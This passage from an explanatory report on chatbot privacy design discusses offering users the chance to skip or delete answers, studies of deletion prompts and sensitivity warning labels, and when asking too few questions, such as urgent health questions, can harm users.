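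### Offering to skip or delete

Skipping a question avoids these problems because the operator never receives the answer. It helps only if people know they can skip, so a chatbot should offer the choice with the question. Nobody seems to have tested how much difference this offer makes in a conversation. Carmichael, Poirier and colleagues (2022), in *Users' Information Disclosure Behaviors during Interactions with Chatbots*, list it as a question for future research.

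A chatbot can offer to delete people's data at the end of a conversation. Leschanowsky and colleagues tested how to make this offer with two chatbots, one that said it could check people's credit card balance and one that took pizza orders and asked for their location. Neither really had access to such data, but participants found the situation fairly realistic. At the end, the chatbot asked each person about their data in one of four ways. The results cover the 373 people who had agreed to give access.

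| What the chatbot asked | Chose deletion (credit card) | Chose deletion (location) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want me to delete your data?" | 73% | 68% |
| Delete it or save it? | 43% | 30% |
| "I will save your data", okay? | About 11% (both chatbots combined) | |
| The same, with 20 seconds to think | About 8% (both chatbots combined) | |

The first and third questions are shortened, and the last two percentages come from the researchers' statistical model. The extra 20 seconds had no significant effect, although the researchers had hoped they would make people reflect.

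Most people accepted whatever the chatbot proposed, whether that was saving their data or deleting them. The wording of the question mattered more than how sensitive the data were or how much people worried about privacy, so it is hard to say which wording revealed what people wanted. The question that named both options put the least pressure on people. A chatbot with no further use for the data could also delete them without asking, since the user gains nothing from storing them.

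### Warning labels

A chatbot could also warn people that a question is sensitive before they answer. Carmichael and colleagues tried this with 19 people in a laboratory in Canada. Each person created profiles on six fictional websites, including a dating site and an insurer's, by answering a chatbot's questions. On some sites, a label beside the chatbot described each question as "general" or "sensitive". Some also showed whether a majority or a minority of other people had answered. Participants could type a dash to skip a question.

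Participants answered 98.4% of the mild questions and 91.0% of the sensitive ones. The "general" label made them significantly more likely to answer mild questions. The "sensitive" label did not significantly reduce answers to sensitive questions (p = 0.11), and neither did the information about other people. These results suggest that reassuring labels encourage disclosure, while warning labels have little effect.

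The evidence is thin, however. Seven of the 19 participants answered everything, which left little room for a warning to work. Each combination of labels also appeared on only one website, so people may have been reacting to the website rather than the labels. On the two sites that showed no information about other people, participants answered slightly more of the sensitive questions with the warning than without it (95.9% against 94.0%).

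Labeling a question "sensitive" also adds little to what people already know, since most can see that a question about their health is personal. A warning might help more on a question that looks harmless, such as one about their employer, where people may not realize that the answer could help identify them.

### When asking too little does harm

Limits on questioning can also be too strict. The GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited, and a health chatbot that never asked about bladder control could tell someone with a spinal emergency to rest in bed. The decision rule allows for this because it counts the size of a benefit as well as its likelihood. Suppose one in 500 people who consult the chatbot about back pain has such an emergency, and getting that person to hospital in time is worth 5,000 points. Asking about bladder control then has an expected improvement of 10 points,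 which outweighs a sensitivity of 4 and a burden of 1, even though the answer will change nothing for the other 499 people.

The chatbot should ask questions like this before it gives advice or asks milder questions, because the user may leave at any moment. It can still limit how often it repeats a question. If the payroll manager ignores the question about her bladder, the chatbot can tell her that new trouble controlling it, together with back pain, means she should go to hospital at once. She can act on that without disclosing anything. The warning is useful even if she answers no, since she may have lied out of embarrassment. But it can't replace the question entirely, because advice is easier to skim past than a question she has to answer.

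Stopping early can also harm people in less dramatic ways. Users of the Healthy Living Coach saw the fewest questions when the most useful ones came first. Knijnenburg suspects that they stopped once the recommendations seemed good enough, and missed better ones. He suggests encouraging users to continue until the only questions left are ones they would find too sensitive. A health chatbot could do this honestly by saying what the next answer could help determine, such as whether an exercise is safe after an old injury.

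Urgency doesn't justify asking for every detail. Someone who tells a chatbot they are in danger may need to say which country they are in, because emergency numbers differ. Their street address would help only if the chatbot could pass it to someone able to come. Safe advice about a child's medicine may depend on the child's age and weight, but not on their name or school.

An operator could still describe almost any question as a matter of safety, much as the attackers in Bagdasarian and colleagues' experiments invented emergencies to obtain data. Clinicians should therefore write the list of urgent questions in advance, and any other question should pass the ordinary test.
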